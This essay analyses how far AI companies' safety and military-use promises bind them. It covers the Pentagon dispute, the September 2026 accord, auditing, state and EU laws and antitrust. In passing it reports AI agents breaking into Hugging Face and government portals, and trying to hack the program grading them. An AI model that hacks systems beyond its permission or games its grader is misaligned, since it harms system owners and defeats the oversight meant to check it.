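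Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added its sentence in February 2025, and OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. The companies may have copied one another or responded to the same pressure, and both explanations fit the competition view. But the later terms, together with California law, still had some effect when OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026.

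### The retreat from bans on military use

Companies have given up limits on military use more completely. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some required certifications, so it may not have given up much. In February 2025 Google dropped both promises, citing global competition for AI leadership.

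OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models also barred military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Anthropic made exceptions for some government agencies in 2024, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* dates the military's use of Claude to that year.

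These reversals are good evidence of how firmly companies hold to a public limit when a powerful customer dislikes it, even though a ban on military work is a different kind of promise from a safety framework. People who believe democracies need the best military AI will see the changes as improvements.

The contracts alone are a weak explanation. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, which is less than a tenth of 1% of Google's annual revenue. The government's goodwill was probably worth more, since the government also decides on antitrust cases, chip exports and AI law. Google's leaders also seem to have gained power over their staff. Employees pushed reluctant executives into the ban in 2018, but executives removed it in 2025 without a revolt on the same scale.

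### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, then fell out with it over the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, NTD reported. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect, and the argument was mostly about whether a supplier may decide how a military uses its product.

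When Anthropic held out, President Trump accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the government and ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a *supply-chain risk*, a legal label for suppliers that could endanger government systems. The label barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts. According to MeriTalk, it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, though not for other work.

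Anthropic could afford to lose $200 million, about 0.3% of its annualised revenue by late 2026. The supply-chain risk label was a bigger threat, because a contractor might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether. Even the appeals court that refused to suspend the label in April thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

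The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful and had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage.
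- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

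Neither court had to decide whether the two limits were wise. The government lost on one legal basis and won on the other, and its win left the restrictions on military use of Claude in place.

This is the clearest case of a leading AI company accepting a serious loss to keep a limit it had set publicly. It doesn't fit a simple version of the elite view, in which leaders pursue profit and officials protect them. Anthropic may have hoped its stand would attract staff and customers, but it probably couldn't have counted on gaining more than it risked. The dispute should also worry critics of elite power, because if a private company can refuse a lawful request from an elected government, a few executives are deciding what the army may do. Someone who approves of Anthropic's limits could still want Congress to set them.

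The competition view better explains what happened next. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, though Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic kept its promise, but the Pentagon could get a similar product elsewhere. The main effect of keeping the promise may have been to make the two limits a public issue.

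Anthropic was defending restrictions on something a customer wanted at the time, whereas the pause promise concerned models that didn't exist yet. That difference matters for how useful commitments are. Mowshowitz similarly has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later.

Anthropic's limits are also narrow. They would not protect foreigners from mass surveillance, and they would allow Claude to help choose targets as long as a person made the final decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the American military had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, but he didn't reject such weapons in principle, and his objection will weaken as models improve. Someone who opposes military AI altogether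 would therefore see the dispute as one between two parties who mostly wanted to work together.

### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

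In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing and said it would consider releasing models with advanced hacking abilities in phases. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed the references to cyber operations, including this passage. Two months later, it released such a model in phases, although no published threshold required it to. The episode is therefore better evidence of its leaders' judgement than of whether their promises bind them.

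Caution is a reasonable explanation, because the danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company also loses sales when it holds back its best model for two months while rivals are close behind, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes restraint impossible.

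But a restricted release also had commercial advantages. It brought publicity, attracted large organisations as customers, needed less computing power than a public release, and made it harder for rivals to train their own models on Mythos's answers. Anthropic's executives also chose which organisations could protect themselves first. Critics of the elite worry about this kind of power even when someone uses it carefully.

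Anthropic's internal records could help separate these motives. If it had enough chips to serve the public in April and still waited for better safeguards, it probably acted out of caution. If it couldn't have served everyone before June, it gave up very little by restricting access.

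## What would make a safety promise binding

Outsiders rarely see the records that would explain why a company held a model back. They would need those records less if breaking a promise reliably hurt the company more than keeping it, because then even a completely selfish company would keep its word.

### A simple test

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when

*p* × L > G.

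Here *p* is the chance that someone catches the company breaking the promise, *L* is what it loses if caught, and *G* is what it gains by breaking it. Economists have analysed crime in much the same way since Gary Becker did so in 1968.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model without the safeguards it promised, but getting caught would cost it $5 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The company would break even if the chance of getting caught were 20%. At 10%, the expected loss is $500 million, so the company breaks the promise, but at 30% the expected loss is $1.5 billion, so it keeps the promise.

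A promise that no law required can become legally binding if an agency treats breaking it as deception. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, fined it $5 billion for violating the settlement. But Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine came out, so investors evidently thought the company could withstand it.

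Catching a company that breaks its promise isn't enough if nobody punishes it. If an auditor has a 50% chance of finding the broken promise, and somebody with the power to punish the company has a 40% chance of acting on the finding, the chance of punishment is only 20%. In the example, that would leave the company indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it.

The test also leaves out sincere values. If the company's leaders would give up $600 million just to keep their word, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough, because that $600 million and the $500 million expected loss together exceed the gain. Outside checks therefore don't have to outweigh the gain on their own, and we can decide that they are useful without first settling whether leaders are sincere. But an executive may collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the company takes the loss, so the person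 deciding may lose much less than the company does.

Fines also can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway, and they are less effective against accidents than against deliberate choices. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running when one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and perhaps nobody ever weighed a gain against a loss. Finally, a company has no need to break a promise it can rewrite without penalty. Anthropic never broke its general promise to pause, because it withdrew the promise first.

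### The White House accord

The "morally binding" accord of 29 September 2026 is a good case for the test. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the six companies that signed it agreed to set up four layers of checks on their frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes.
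2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. None of the four layers defines a dangerous level of capability or obliges a company to delay a model, so a company could carry out all four and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

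The accord does little to increase what a company would lose by breaking it. It states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without naming any, and Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says existing laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Sacks has a point, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful beforehand, but his argument is weakest for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

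The audits should do more to raise the chance of detection. *Third-party audits* are checks of a company's claims by a body the company does not control. Under the accord, however, each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the report. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomes the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency. A private report can still have some effect, because shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore a serious warning, and a written audit therefore makes it riskier for a board to do nothing. That effect depends largely on whether anyone outside the company learns of the warning.

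Supporters of the accord see it as a reasonable balance. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thinks it leaves companies enough freedom to innovate, including in safety. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

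Both readings fit the text, since the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The accord will have been a useful draft if Congress does so, but the critics will have been right if companies cite it as a reason for Congress to wait. The government has at least put somebody in charge of the subject. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it will include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force would make punishment more likely if it received the auditors' reports and had the power to act on them.

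### Offers to slow down

The accord followed a more ambitious set of promises. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on the risks can catch up. Within nine hours, the leaders of the other three big developers had endorsed it. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, explains that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors across the industry, and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to hack the program grading them.

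Amodei also admits the weakness of Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He therefore wants evaluators to work inside each company, which amounts to asking for a higher *p* in the test.

Each offer to slow down came with conditions, or left the hard part to somebody else.

| Who | What they proposed or endorsed | What it depends on |
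|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Slower growth in abilities, with evaluators inside companies | America's lead over China |
| Musk, September | Companies test one another's models before release | Rivals taking part, including three or four Chinese ones |
| Hassabis, September | Amodei's general direction | Details that "need working through" |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Limits that nobody passes without adequate safeguards | Agreement among developers |
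| Kaplan, December | Sharing figures and collaborating | Finding a measure that works |

Amodei sets the most exact condition. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Raschka's comparison suggests that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, are about three months behind. If that is the lead, and American developers halve their speed while Chinese ones keep their pace, the lead will be gone in six months. That would be useful time for testing, but much less than the two years in Ball's title.

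A conditional offer may be sincere or just an easy way to look cautious. Musk, for example, risks little by offering to open his models to rivals if several Chinese companies join in. We can learn more from whether a leader works to bring the condition about. Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks shortly before he signed the accord. In November he followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

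In a post that Berkowitz quotes, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, and said that otherwise their call for a slowdown would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". The dare is less fair than it sounds, because a company can sincerely want a general slowdown without wanting to slow down alone. But David Karpf is understandably suspicious, and points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down equally, and may even gain.

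OpenAI gave mixed signals. On the day of the accord, Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", and the company had halted a model's rollout the day before. That same day it announced many products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed a more concrete form of pacing on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move the limits as safety improves. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

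To make a safety promise binding, rivals need a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. An auditor can check whether a model's perplexity on a fixed text is above or below 4, whereas rivals who promise only to be "careful" will argue about what they meant.

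Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

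Kaplan's objections are good, and they apply to some extent to any single number. Companies could agree on several measures, including tests of what a model can do, but each added measure gives them more to argue about. Neither proposal as reported includes a penalty. If one company passed a limit early, its rivals could abandon the limits too. That prospect would deter a company that fears a race, but not one that expects to win it.

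### Who audits, and who reads the audit

Events in 2026 suggest that outsiders can find problems that companies miss. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents gained access to websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI didn't notice. Görgen writes that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions.

But an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, in western India, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund,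 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories polluted less.

The auditors' honesty therefore depended heavily on who hired them, and the factories responded to honest audits. AI auditors have a harder job because there is no agreed limit for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, whereas Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. The factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down.

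Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, makes the same point about punishment. She told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems, and clear responsibility for doing so.

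The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal backed by OpenAI, would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A legal right of entry would improve on the present arrangement, in which evaluators stay only as long as the company wants them. Bogen's objection would still apply if the evaluators had full access but no power to stop what the company was doing.

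Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, which would test advanced models before release. Hassabis proposed it in July 2026 and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The authority can do so because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a government agency supervises it.

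The AI version, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, may lack both features. Its founders hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Görgen, Altman told employees that the developers would have to create it without the government. In that case, a member could leave as soon as a rule became expensive, and Chinese developers and most makers of open-weight models might never join.

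Voluntary safety bodies can work when members have a lot to lose from one another's mistakes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the grades affect their insurance premiums. The operators knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI companies may now have a similar fear, but a government regulator has always backed the nuclear institute.

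The proposed authority would also decide how companies report incidents, and OpenAI's record on reporting is poor. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. It then left the case off the list of incidents it published with its own reporting rules.

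### People inside the company

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A law protecting employees who take such warnings outside the company would be one of the cheapest ways to make detection more likely.

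California's Senate Bill 53 partly protects whistleblowers. It forbids developers to punish employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if those employees report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, might therefore have had trouble relying on it. The law also doesn't protect staff who see something alarming but whose jobs don't involve safety.

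Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people with valuable shares. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive between 10% and 30% of the larger fines that result from their information. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more, about $2 million, when he refused to promise OpenAI that he would stay silent.

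### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now turn parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | Similar, with more detailed frameworks | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
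| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny compared with the gain in the example. Even if California were certain to catch a company, a $1 million fine would offset only a thousandth of a $1 billion gain, so the state would need to prove a thousand separate violations before the fines alone made the promise worth keeping.

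The European fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1.95 billion for Anthropic at its late-2026 rate of $65 billion a year. That would make breaking the promise in the example unprofitable if the chance of punishment were above 51%. The European Commission can also demand information, examine a model, and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Withdrawal could cost the company far more than the fine.

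California's law does more to help detect broken promises. A company violates the law by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about how it is following its framework, so a press release can become evidence against it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only its own staff use. These duties could produce the facts that customers, shareholders or injured people need to sue, and those lawsuits could cost the company much more than $1 million.

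The law has two large gaps. Companies can still weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. And an incident mostly has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe to be reportable, although a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way also counts. A company might not have to report an agent that broke into a health portal and did little damage.

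The record of enforcement is short. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune. The dispute illustrates how a company can use vague wording as a defence when the law holds it to a document it wrote itself. Görgen's account of the break-ins mentions a lawsuit by a legal advocacy group under California's anti-hacking law, but no penalty under SB 53. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

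California passed the first law on standards for AI audits in September 2026, according to The News International. If the standards stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, they could matter more than a larger fine, because a company can be fined only if someone detects the violation.

### The antitrust problem

AI companies that agree to slow down together may violate American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic example is an agreement to produce less so that prices stay high. A court could see an agreement among several AI companies to delay their best models in much the same way.

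On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). It isn't illegal for rivals to hold the same opinion, or even to act alike if each decides independently, so the subscribers must show that the companies agreed on something. Altman's post that "we need to pace the frontier" is weak evidence of that. Regular private meetings about standards would be stronger evidence if anyone there discussed release dates.

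Good intentions may not protect a real agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional body's rule that stopped American engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a professional body couldn't set this decision aside just because it thought competition unsafe.

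This conflicts with the test. A joint promise to slow down is more reliable if the companies fix a limit, monitor one another and punish anyone who passes it, but those same features make it look more like a cartel. Legal suspicion of such a deal is reasonable, because a slowdown could hurt customers. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a year's delay could be very profitable for companies that already have something to sell.

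Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In that guidance, regulators could distinguish sharing a method for testing models, which seems fairly safe legally, from agreeing on when to release them, which doesn't.

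The companies could avoid most of the antitrust problem by asking for a law. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition, and a company that slows down to comply with a law isn't conspiring with anyone. A law would also bind developers that would never have joined the agreement.

### When the enforcer can't be trusted

A regulator may serve the companies, or politicians who want to punish a particular company, and either would make safety promises less reliable.

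A regulator can depend too much on the industry it oversees, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than its own staff did. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face a larger gap in knowledge and would have to compete with AI companies for staff. If it relied on the companies to tell it whether their models were safe, its approval might reassure the public without making broken promises more likely to be caught.

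Abuse of power weakens a safety promise in a different way, by exposing companies to punishment even when they keep their promises. The company in the example compares its expected losses from breaking the promise and from keeping it. Suppose the regulator punishes 30% of companies that break their promises, but also 20% of those that keep them, because it dislikes their leaders or their politics. Breaking the promise then adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of a $5 billion loss. The added expected loss is $500 million, less than the $1 billion gain, so the promise isn't binding even though the regulator looks strict.

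In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction. But he warned that it gave the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion over which models to examine that officials could "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this worry is realistic. Khanna's proposal that auditors report to a federal agency carries the same risk if the president can fire the agency's head at will.

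Some safeguards help against both favoritism and retaliation. An agency that publishes its standards in advance can't easily excuse a friend or invent a violation for an enemy. Auditors could send their findings to two bodies, such as a federal agency and a state attorney general, so that neither could suppress them alone. Courts can also review penalties, though Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling against the Pentagon.
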